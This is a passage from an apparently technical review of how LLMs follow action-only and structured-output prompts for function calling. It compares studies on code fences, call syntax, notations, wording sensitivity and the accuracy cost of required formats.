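Stripping the fences would have made nearly all of Sonnet 5's fenced replies valid, but fewer than half of Haiku's. Nearly all the replies that still failed were too long. Without fences, 144 of Haiku's 166 first replies would have passed at the entity step, but only 21 of 166 at the fact step, which required a summary of at most 250 characters.

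The fence also hid the length error from the model. Pydantic reported only that the reply wasn't valid JSON, so Haiku removed the fence and then failed again because its text was too long. It ran out of attempts 24 times, always with a text that was too long. In 23 of those cases, it had received the length error only once before its last attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before generating the error message, but did not test this.

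Part of each failure rate comes from the schema rather than from how well the model follows instructions. Sonnet 4.6's texts mostly exceeded their length limits by a little, on average 9% in one field and 15% in another. When Verma checked the same stored replies against looser limits, all 18 length failures passed and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

Stronger wording may have helped Haiku somewhat. It used fences in 49% of its attempts with the standard prompt and 25% with a prompt that showed a correct and an incorrect example. Even with a prompt full of warnings that told it in capitals not to use fences, it used them in 34% of attempts. The two alternative prompts were tried far fewer times and on a slightly different mix of questions, so Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is better.

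### Chat templates and trained call syntax

Verma tested no open-weight models. Developers can read the chat templates for these models, which handle system prompts differently. Qwen and Llama templates have a system role. Google's Gemma 3 has only user and model roles, and its template puts the system prompt at the start of the first user message.

Gemma 3 performs fairly well on action-only prompts despite lacking a system role. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B scored 81.8% on BFCL's hand-written single-turn tests in prompt mode, and 74.5% on the user-contributed tests. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a system role, scored 85.2% and 70.4%. The two models also differ in size and training, so these numbers could hide a small effect of the template.

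Moving text between roles within one model is a better test. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how often open models call a tool when the wording of a question changes. For a given wording, the share of questions on which a model called a tool changed by up to a half when the description of the tools moved into the system turn. An instruction's position can therefore matter a great deal, but the effect varied with the wording, so this isn't evidence that the system turn is always the better place.

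Developers have also trained their models on different ways of writing a call. Sassella and colleagues list the parser that their vLLM server needed for each family. The robot's call looks roughly like this in each syntax:

| Model | Parser | Form of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | hermes | JSON object with the keys `name` and `arguments`, between two tags |
| Llama-3.1-8B | llama3_json | JSON object with the keys `name` and `parameters`, without tags |
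| Llama-3.2-3B | llama3_json or pythonic | The same JSON object, or `[move_to(x=20, y=30)]` |
| Ministral-3-8B | mistral | A special marker followed by the call |
| gpt-oss-20b | openai | A separate message addressed to the function, with JSON arguments |

A prompt that asks Llama-3.1-8B for the key `arguments` specifies a slightly different format from the one the model was trained on. The parser also has to match the model's output format. When Sassella and colleagues tried the pythonic parser on the Gemma models, it couldn't read their output.

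How much this practice matters is hard to predict. Sassella and colleagues ran GPT-5 nano on BFCL both ways:

| GPT-5 nano | Native function calling | Prompt mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, hand-written tests | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| Single-turn, user-contributed tests | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Multi-turn tests | 37.0% | 0.8% |

For single calls, a text prompt worked about as well as the native interface the model was trained on, or better. Over several turns, the model succeeded almost only with the native interface. Claude-4-Sonnet showed a different pattern in *MCPVerse*, where it lost nearly half its score in prompt mode even with few tools.

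Sassella and colleagues tested both modes where a model supported both, and reported the better result. Both Llama models did better in prompt mode. This may be because BFCL's prompt specifies a list of Python-style calls, which is one of the two syntaxes listed for Llama-3.2-3B, so the prompt may closely match its training. A trained syntax can also have faults. Because of a known problem in its message format, gpt-oss-20b scored zero on every test that needed parallel calls, which lowered its score on the hand-written tests to 33.8%.

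Comparing native calls with prompt mode changes the syntax, the instructions and the parser all at once. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) describes a narrower test that compares three prompts: long function-calling instructions, a single sentence telling the model to put the function's name under the key `name`, and the same sentence with the key `function`. If the short sentence helps as much as the long instructions, the model could already choose a function and only needed to be told the expected key.

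### Notations the model has rarely seen

Syntax can be unfamiliar in a more basic way. Kutschka and Geiger replaced JSON with two compact notations that few models can have seen often in training. TOON drops quotation marks and braces and uses indentation instead. TRON names a group of keys once and then lists only the values. The robot's call could look like this:

```
JSON    {"name": "move_to", "arguments": {"x": 20, "y": 30}}

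TOON    name: move_to
        arguments:
          x: 20
          y: 30

TRON    class A: x,y
        {"name": "move_to", "arguments": A(20,30)}
```

The study tested five open-weight configurations on four benchmarks, all in prompt mode. Two of the five were Qwen3-32B with its reasoning trace on and off. In one experiment, the models read function descriptions and results in the new notation but still wrote their calls in JSON. In the other, they also wrote their calls in the new notation. The prompts explained the notation and showed the format of a valid reply.

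The first experiment gave these scores on the BFCL tests with hand-written requests:

| Accuracy, calls written in JSON | Reads JSON | Reads TOON | Reads TRON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 93.3% | 63.1% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7% | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 85.5% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

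With JSON, the five configurations were within about 11 points of each other, but with TOON they were up to 39 points apart. Mistral-Small lost 36 points, even though it still had to write the same JSON. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that smaller models with little exposure to TOON are especially vulnerable on this benchmark. On a different benchmark, MCPToolBenchPP, Mistral-Small instead gained 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON, possibly because the shorter descriptions made a very long prompt less cluttered.

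The two Qwen3 rows come from the same parameters, so size and family can't explain the difference. Reasoning first apparently let the model work out an unfamiliar notation before writing a call. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill also reasons before it answers, and it lost about as much as Qwen3-32B did without reasoning.

Writing calls in the new notations was harder still, and scores on the same tests fell to between 52% and 65% for Mistral-Small, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B with reasoning. In most configurations, accuracy fell almost to zero on tests that needed several calls at once. Mistral-Small's TOON score was slightly higher when it also wrote its calls in TOON (57.1%), so some of its earlier loss may have come from reading one notation and writing another.

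In pilot runs, Kutschka and Geiger first asked for TOON after the label "Action Input:", which many older agent prompts use, and the models went back to JSON. They fixed this by requiring the whole reply to be one TOON or TRON document. A familiar label apparently leads models to use the notation that usually follows it, even when the instructions require a different one.

Llama-4-Scout scored 85.5% on BFCL with JSON but 0% on MCPToolBenchPP with all three notations, including JSON. The MCPToolBenchPP prompt required some reasoning, then a marker on its own line, then the call. Kutschka and Geiger attribute the zeros to the model's failure to follow this layout. Llama-4-Scout also put code fences around replies that should have been plain text. Before the reported runs, Kutschka and Geiger changed their parser to look inside fences, because the fences alone would otherwise have ruined whole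 sets of results.

#### How one bad call spreads

In a task with many steps, each unreadable call uses up tokens and one of the steps the task allows. Suppose a robot's software expects TOON and the model writes its first call in JSON. The parser rejects the call, and the robot doesn't move. The software adds the failed reply and an error message to the conversation and prompts the model again. The model then processes the longer conversation, reasons about the error, and writes another call, which may also fail.

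A model that breaks the format slightly more often than another can do much worse on long tasks. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with up to 20 rounds per task, Qwen3-32B used 41% more tokens when it wrote its calls in TOON than in JSON, with or without reasoning, although TOON was supposed to save tokens. Its success rate fell from 5.7% to 1.1% with reasoning and from 6.8% to 1.7% without. On StableToolBench, another multi-turn benchmark, the reasoning version used 49% more tokens with TRON, and its success rate fell from 32.4% to 19.1%.

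### Code instead of JSON

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because results also vary between models when both notations are familiar to all of them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compared native JSON calls with Python scripts on 309 BFCL requests, using 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The averages were close, at 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code, but individual models differed much more. The table also shows a second test with 52 requests that need a chain of calls, each using the result of the previous one.

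| Accuracy | Main test, JSON | Main test, code | Chains, JSON | Chains, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |

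On the main test, code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The exceptions were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. The prompt required real line breaks in scripts, but all three models wrote a backslash and the letter n instead, so Python stopped with a syntax error.

The mistake probably has to do with the model passing the whole script as a JSON string to one function, `execute`. JSON represents a line break inside a string as a backslash and an n, and if a model escapes the line break twice, the script contains those two characters instead of a line break. These models may have known Python well but failed to encode it correctly in JSON. The paper does not identify the cause.

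The paper attributes the differences mainly to newer generations of models handling code better. The release dates don't fit this very well, since GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) made the mistake and GPT-5-nano (August 2025) didn't. The paper also says that all five Anthropic models matched or beat JSON in every additional test, but Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points on chains.

The same model also did not make the mistake consistently. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with code than with JSON on chains, which usually need scripts of several lines. In another test with 31 requests, its accuracy with code rose from 45.2% to 80.6% when the prompt contained 128 functions instead of just the relevant ones. The samples are small, but such a large change suggests that the surrounding text can trigger or suppress a formatting habit.

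Whether a model can reliably write many parallel JSON calls also depends on the company that made it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every call when asked for up to 70, began to omit some at 72, and failed every request for 100. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 JSON calls without omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 had no trouble making 100 calls when it wrote code instead, because a script can use a loop.

### Wording and size

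A change in wording can make a prompt fail on one model even when the notation stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models the same questions in five wordings, along with a description of tools they could call in plain text. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four wordings, it called the right tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms in prose instead of calling the tool and got the answer wrong.

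A request to give only the answer was often the most harmful phrase. Models may read it as an instruction to skip the tool call too. On questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every case under one wording and in fewer than a third under another, a gap of 69 percentage points that shrank to 9 when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the phrase. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of cases with the phrase and in at least 61% under the other wordings.

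Other models barely reacted to the phrase but had their own sensitivities. For the molecule questions, the table gives the gap between the wording with the most calls and the one with the fewest, in percentage points:

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text calls | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| Without the request for the answer alone | 35 | 21 | 8 |
| Refusing an answer without a call once | 1 | 14 | 21 |
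| A different description of the tools | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Native interface | 0 | – | 0 |

Refusing the first answer that came without a call fixed the problem for Qwen3-8B and did almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the phrase had roughly the opposite effect on the two models. The new description and the native interface helped every model tested with them, but only on questions the tool could answer directly. On maths problems, where the tools return intermediate values, Qwen3-8B's use of native calls still ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording.

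An action-only prompt is more likely to run into this problem than an ordinary one because it restricts what the model may write. "Return only the answer" could suppress the function call that the program needs, while "return only function calls" makes clear that calls are allowed. The study did not test prompts that demand only a call, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Leaderboards rarely show how sensitive a model is to the prompt's format. Gorilla, the project behind BFCL, announced a test of format sensitivity with version 4 of the benchmark in July 2025. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a program that runs the benchmark, lists the test alongside web search and memory, but the result doesn't count towards the overall score. A model can therefore rank highly and still do badly with a developer's own format, especially if its rank comes from native function calls.

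Model size only partly explains these differences. In the Qwen3 family, how often the 4B and 8B models called a tool depended on the wording, while the models from 14B upwards called one almost regardless of it. But Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study and one generation older, varied the most. On BFCL, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had the same overall score, 68.5%. In Verma's tests, GPT-4o-mini failed slightly less often than GPT-4o. Larger models may follow formats better within one generation, but a developer can't use size to compare models from different families.

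### Does the rule weaken over a long conversation?

A system prompt stands at the start of a conversation, and every turn moves it further from the next reply. It seems natural that a model would gradually forget to write only actions. The evidence for this is thin, partly because success on long tasks falls even when the rule doesn't weaken at all. If each reply is readable with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ replies are readable is

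$$P(\text{all readable}) = p^n$$

If a model follows the format in each reply with probability $p = 0.98$, independently of its other replies, the chance that all $n = 20$ replies in a conversation are readable is $p^n$, or about 67%. About a third of such conversations would contain at least one unreadable reply, even though the model is as likely to follow the format in the last turn as in the first. To show that the rule weakens during a conversation, a study would have to report how often the model breaks the format at each turn.

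BFCL's multi-turn scores don't show whether a model's output format weakens over a long conversation. A conversation counts as a success only if every turn is right, and wrong functions and values also count as failures. GPT-5 nano's 0.8% in prompt mode could come from a weakening format or from a prompt that never suited long conversations. The open model EngGPT2-16B-A3B scored 1.0% with native calls, but Sassella and colleagues found that it kept producing consistent calls across the turns and failed on details.

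In Verma's study, compliance with the prompt improved as the conversation went on. Haiku 4.5 put code fences around all 475 of its first replies, 165 of its second attempts and none of its later ones. These conversations were short, and an error message came before every new attempt, so they show how well a model responds to correction. The software started a new conversation for each of the three steps, and Haiku began every one with a fence, so the correction didn't carry over. A program that clears the history between tasks is therefore likely to get the same first mistake each time, unless the correction is in the system prompt.

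Long inputs can weaken the format rule within a single turn. Kate and colleagues saw Mistral Large answer in prose when its prompt contained hundreds of functions. A long conversation also makes the input longer, but if the agent works correctly, much of the added text is the model's own valid calls, which may act as demonstrations and keep the format stable. A few malformed calls in the history could have the opposite effect. Developers can check this by logging the share of rejected replies at each turn.

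### Which causes the evidence separates

The effect of notation is the best established. When Kutschka and Geiger changed the notation but kept the model and test questions the same, accuracy fell by more than 30 points in several cases. Their study also separates the effect of reasoning from the effects of model size and family, at least for Qwen3-32B. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolate the effect of wording in a similar way, by comparing each model with itself. These experiments show that changing the notation or wording can make a prompt fail, but they don't explain why the same change hurts one model and not another.

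Training is the likely reason, but none of these studies varied it. Most comparisons of native calls with prompt mode change both the call syntax and the interface that delivers it, so they can't separate the effect of the syntax a model was trained on from the effect of the interface. A cleaner experiment would keep the same plain-text prompt and parser, and ask Llama and Qwen models for calls in their own family's syntax and then in the other's. If each did better with its own, that would show that trained syntax is a cause.

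The effect of the system role is similarly hard to isolate. Moving a description from one turn to another changes both its role and its distance from the reply, and Gemma and Llama differ in nearly every respect. Model size is also hard to separate from generation. Researchers can count code fences precisely, but saying that a model tends to use them only describes the failure. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and received the same prompt, and nothing published about them explains why only one of them used fences.

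## Whether forbidding prose makes the model's choices worse

Suppose a user tells the robot to drive to the point halfway between a door at (5, 0) and a table at (35, 60). A model that may explain itself can write that half of 5 + 35 is 20 and half of 0 + 60 is 30, and then call `robot.move_to(20, 30)`. Under an action-only prompt, the model has to write the call without first writing out the arithmetic.

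The case against forbidding prose is a generalisation from goals like this one. The argument is that models work problems out in the text they write, so they choose worse functions and values when an action-only rule removes that text.

There is good reason to think that models need to write text when a choice takes many steps to work out. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can only carry out a long chain of steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that need only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the input is. A command like "move to (20, 30)" takes hardly any steps, because the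 model only has to copy the two numbers.

A model under an action-only rule can sometimes still reason in words. The rule doesn't cover a hidden reasoning trace, and the required format can include a field for reasoning. Nearly all the experiments on this question used such a field, so they measured the effect of requiring a format rather than the effect of forbidding the model to reason in words.

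### A disputed result from 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the worry widely known by reporting that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON or XML. Johnson and Pain quote one of the larger losses, 27.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The formats required in *Let Me Speak Freely?* had just two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, so the models could still reason in words.

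In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the result on behalf of .txt, which makes Outlines, a library that forces models to follow a format. The company had an interest in the outcome, but Kurt's main objections rest on prompts and outputs that Tam and colleagues had published. In the task with the worst result, the model had to join the last letters of four names. Llama-3-8B scored about 70% in prose and under 10% with JSON. But the JSON prompt that Kurt found in the data contained the instruction to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields, so a low score with that prompt is weak evidence about JSON.

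The scores for prose answers also depended on the parser. One set of recorded answers to the same task scored 35% correct with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku as the parser, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns.

Kurt then reran three tasks with better prompts:

| Accuracy of Llama-3-8B | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

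Kurt concludes that structure improves performance, but the gains are small. On the 150 last-letter questions, a four-point gain is six answers. Both runs of that task also used the same JSON prompt and differed only in whether the software blocked invalid tokens, so the comparison measures the effect of forcing JSON on a model that has already been asked for it. A prose version with a different prompt reached 66%. Kurt makes a good case that poor prompts caused the most alarming result of 2024, but doesn't show that asking for a format leaves performance unharmed. Kurt also gave the model up to 250 characters for reasoning, so neither side tested a prompt that allows only the answer.

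### The format tax

Lee and colleagues ran a larger experiment with matched prompts. They define the *format tax* as the accuracy a model loses when it has to use a format:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{score}_{\text{free-form}} - \text{score}_{\text{required format}}$$

The tests covered ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Each format had a section for reasoning, followed by one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format, so the loss of accuracy reflects wrong answers, not formatting errors.

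Six of the models had open weights. With three tasks, four formats, and a run with and without constrained decoding for each, they gave 144 comparisons with free-form answers. The difference was statistically significant in 76 of them, and in 72 of those the format made the model worse. The losses were unevenly spread:

| Task | Comparisons | Significant losses | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
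| Maths | 48 | 40 | 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 48 | 26 | 2 |
| Science questions | 48 | 6 | 1 |

The science set is much smaller, which makes a loss of the same size harder to detect.

To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues compared runs that differed only in whether the software blocked invalid tokens. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered them by another 1.6. Blocking also raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. A developer who only asks for a format therefore still gets most of the loss, along with many more incorrectly formatted replies. Most of the loss remained when the prompt described the format in more detail or included examples.

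A request for JSON may hurt even when the JSON has room for reasoning because models seem to write less working, or different working, when they must follow a format. Of the formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer, in over 40% of cases at the extremes. This is only a correlation, but it counts against an earlier guess by Kokane and colleagues that extra spaces, colons and indentation made structured replies longer.

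The four closed models gave a different picture. Without constrained decoding, their average changes in accuracy were:

| Model | Average change with a required format |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 points |

GPT-5.4 nano scored 13.5 points higher on the logic puzzles with JSON. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that it and Grok solved only with a format, and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. The reasoning field apparently led both models to work through the clues more carefully.

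It isn't clear why format requirements hurt the newer closed models less. None of the open models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the difference could come from size as well as training. Even so, when the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points, because it wrote valid XML but filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

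### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. With a *second pass*, the model first answers freely, without hearing about any format, and a second call then gives it the question, its own answer and the format instructions. With a *reasoning trace*, there is only one call, and the model thinks before it starts the formatted reply. On the maths problems, both methods removed nearly all of the loss:

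| Change from free-form, maths | One pass | Second pass | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

The last column compares formatted and free-form answers when both follow a trace. It shows how little the format matters once the model has reasoned. Less than 3% of the sentences in the traces were about the format.

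Across all three tasks, a second pass significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. A trace improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11, including eight on logic puzzles. Some of those losses may come from the 8,192-token limit on replies. OLMo 3 7B solved 69.3% of the puzzles in free form without a trace but only 51.7% with one, which suggests that it often reached the limit.

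The second pass probably helps partly by improving the answer itself, not just its format. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher with a second pass than in free form, which reformatting alone couldn't have achieved. The second call includes the question again, so the model can correct a poor answer or finish an incomplete one. The second pass also roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay that a robot's user may notice.

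### The 36-point loss of Claude Haiku 4.5

In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection fell from 88.7% in free form to 52.5% with JSON. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had measured a gain of 1.1 points with JSON for the same model on MATH-500.

Most of the difference comes from the limit on the length of a reply. Fan's JSON object was very long. Before giving the answer, the model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list all known and unknown values, name potential pitfalls, check every step and describe an alternative method. Haiku often hit the limit before it had finished:

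| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Limit in tokens | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON object | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON object | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON object | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrinks from 36.2 points to 4.7. The length of the object probably accounts for most of the remaining loss. When Fan asked for just a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free-form answers in the same set of runs. The problems were as hard as before, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the loss. A call to `move_to` takes perhaps 20 tokens, so the robot's software won't have Haiku's problem unless its developer requires a long piece of text with every call.

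Fan's own explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for limited capacity, and only strong models have enough for both. The best evidence is GPT-4o-mini, whose score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% although none of its replies hit the length limit. A prompt that asked for the same sections in ordinary prose lowered the score only to 53.7%, so the JSON accounts for the other 19 points of the drop.

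The evidence on strong models is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with and without the long object. In a later check, it scored 60% and 63% with the long object, while its results with shorter formats and in free form stayed the same. Fan keeps the original figures and blames the drop on changes in how the provider serves the model. That may be right, but only the result that supports the claim changed. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a drop that isn't statistically significant on its own. With extended thinking, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

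Another study suggests that format often has no effect. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference to try to separate the effect of format from that of other differences between runs. According to Fan's summary, it found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect also depended on the specific instructions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is consistent with the benefit of reasoning traces in the open models.

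The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The significant losses in *The Format Tax* come mostly from small open models on problems with many steps, and even there about half of the comparisons showed no significant effect. Fan found no significant effect on the easy problems of GSM8K for any of the four models, so a study with other models and tasks could well find almost no effect.

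### Taking the reasoning away

An action-only prompt normally has no reasoning field. Fan also tested that case, with a prompt that asked for "ONLY this JSON", an object with a single number.

| Accuracy on hard maths | Free-form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% |
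| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% |

GPT-4o behaved just as the argument predicts. It lost 39 points without a place to reason, and a single reasoning field restored them all.

The ban barely hurt the other three models, which is surprising for competition problems. On the problems that Haiku and Sonnet both solved in free form, Haiku had used a median of 665 tokens, so it seems unlikely that it could solve them without writing any text. It may have written out its working despite the prompt. Fan's scorer would have accepted this, because it took the last number in a reply when it found no JSON answer. If so, the ban's effect on accuracy depends on whether the model obeys it. GPT-4o obeyed and got the answers wrong, while Haiku's correct answers would have come in replies that a strict parser would reject.

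An API can enforce the rule more firmly than a prompt. With *forced function calling*, the developer sets an option that requires the model to reply with a function call, and in practice the models then write nothing before the call. Fan compared this with other ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini:

| How GPT-4o-mini had to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free-form text | 60% |
| Function call in a separate, second round | 59% |
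| Free choice between text and a function call | 57% |
| Reasoning in prose, then a short JSON object | 55% |
| The API's JSON mode, with no fixed fields | 51% |
| Long JSON object | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

The 57% in the third row is less useful than it looks, because the model called the function in only 8 of 100 replies. Given the same free choice, GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 replies. Its accuracy was 57%, about the same as its 56% in free form.

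The loss of written reasoning may not fully explain the fall to 10%. The forced calls had a median length of 328 tokens, not far below the 436 tokens of JSON mode, which scored 51%. The model must have written something into the arguments, but the prompts that Fan prints don't include the function's parameters. Their order could matter a lot, because a model writes from left to right and a reasoning field can improve the answer only if it comes first. The result also comes from one small model and one function, so it isn't good evidence of how much function calling typically lowers scores.

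A developer can allow reasoning and still make the action easy to find. One of Fan's prompts tells the model to solve the problem in prose, then write a fixed separator and give the result as JSON. The program ignores everything before the separator. Haiku scored 82.0% with this prompt, up from 54.3% with the long JSON object, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, up from 37.4%. The new prompt also asked for a much shorter object, so delaying the formatting doesn't explain the whole gain, especially for Haiku, which had kept running out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with an object of similar length and no prose phase, so reasoning first probably added about ten points for that model.

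### Choosing tools with YES and NO

Doing mathematics is very different from deciding which function to call. Johnson and Pain tested that decision directly by comparing the models' native function calls with the plain-word lists described earlier, in which the model writes each tool's name followed by YES or NO. They used 32 invented messages, half to a music venue's customer service chatbot and half to a mental health chatbot. The two chatbots had seven and eight tools, and a reply was correct only if it chose exactly the right set.

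Across ten models, accuracy was 69.1% with native calls and 87.5% with the lists. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points and closed ones 10.6.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of forbidding prose, because both versions allowed it. Each list had a line for "Thinking" at the top, and the prompts for native calls also told the models to output their thoughts before calling the tools. The models may not always have done so with native calls, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differed on this in Fan's test.

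Several other differences could explain the gain. The list makes the model decide about every tool in turn, and Johnson and Pain found that messages requiring several tools failed more often with native calls. Native calls also depend on the provider's software to produce and read them, which a plain list avoids. One of the reworded prompts for native calls mistakenly uses the website tool's description for the tool that recalls the last conversation. That can't explain the overall result, because the gain was larger with the original wording (21.2 points) than with the reworded prompts (15.4 points).

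None of the tools took arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether models fill in the right values, which a robot's software also needs.

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own code and 14 models. The lists won again, with 62.3% against 47.4%, but the results for individual models changed a great deal. Seven models that appear in both studies show how much:

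| Accuracy | Original, native calls | Original, lists | Replication, native calls | Replication, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72% | 82% | 59.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |

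Kimi K2 had the largest gain in the original study and none in the replication. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 34, though the replication has only six of its eight test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.8% with native calls in the replication and 85% in the original. Somma and colleagues suggest that the way they accessed the model may explain the difference. They accessed every model through one platform, Sage.is AI-UI, which is also the affiliation on their paper. A fault in that software seems more likely than such a large difference in the model.

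Somma and colleagues emphasise that the lists reduced errors by 93%, from 755 to 51. But 627 of the 755 errors came from two models, Mistral 7B and a Qwen3 vision model. Mistral 7B has no native function calling, so it failed all 320 native-call trials. Somma and colleagues counted both models as 0% with native calls. A simple average over the other 12 models gives 56.1% for native calls and 64.6% for lists, which shrinks the gap from 14.9 points to 8.5. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4 as well shrinks it to about 5 points. The claim by Somma and colleagues that the choice for production systems is "not a close contest" is far too strong for these numbers.

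DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 nano gained at least ten points from the lists in both studies, so the method is worth trying with some models. But the studies provide almost no evidence about whether forbidding prose makes a model's choices worse.

### From mathematics to short function calls

The large losses come from problems that need pages of working, and most function calls need very little. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where an answer must be in the right format to be correct. A grammar for the robot's calls rules out functions that don't exist, whereas XML tags around a maths answer don't help make it correct.

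In the most relevant comparison, from Kutschka and Geiger's tests of notations, Qwen3-32B handled BFCL's hand-written requests just as well without its reasoning trace as with it when everything was in ordinary JSON. The trace helped only with unfamiliar notations, so simple requests in a familiar notation apparently didn't require reasoning.

Very short answers contain no reasoning that a data format could remove, so they also make it possible to test the effect of the format alone. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", in prose and in data formats. Only six of the 44 models clearly changed their answers, all towards the most common choice. These requests have no correct answer, so the results don't show whether the choices got worse, but they suggest that for most models the format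 alone changes a short choice only slightly.

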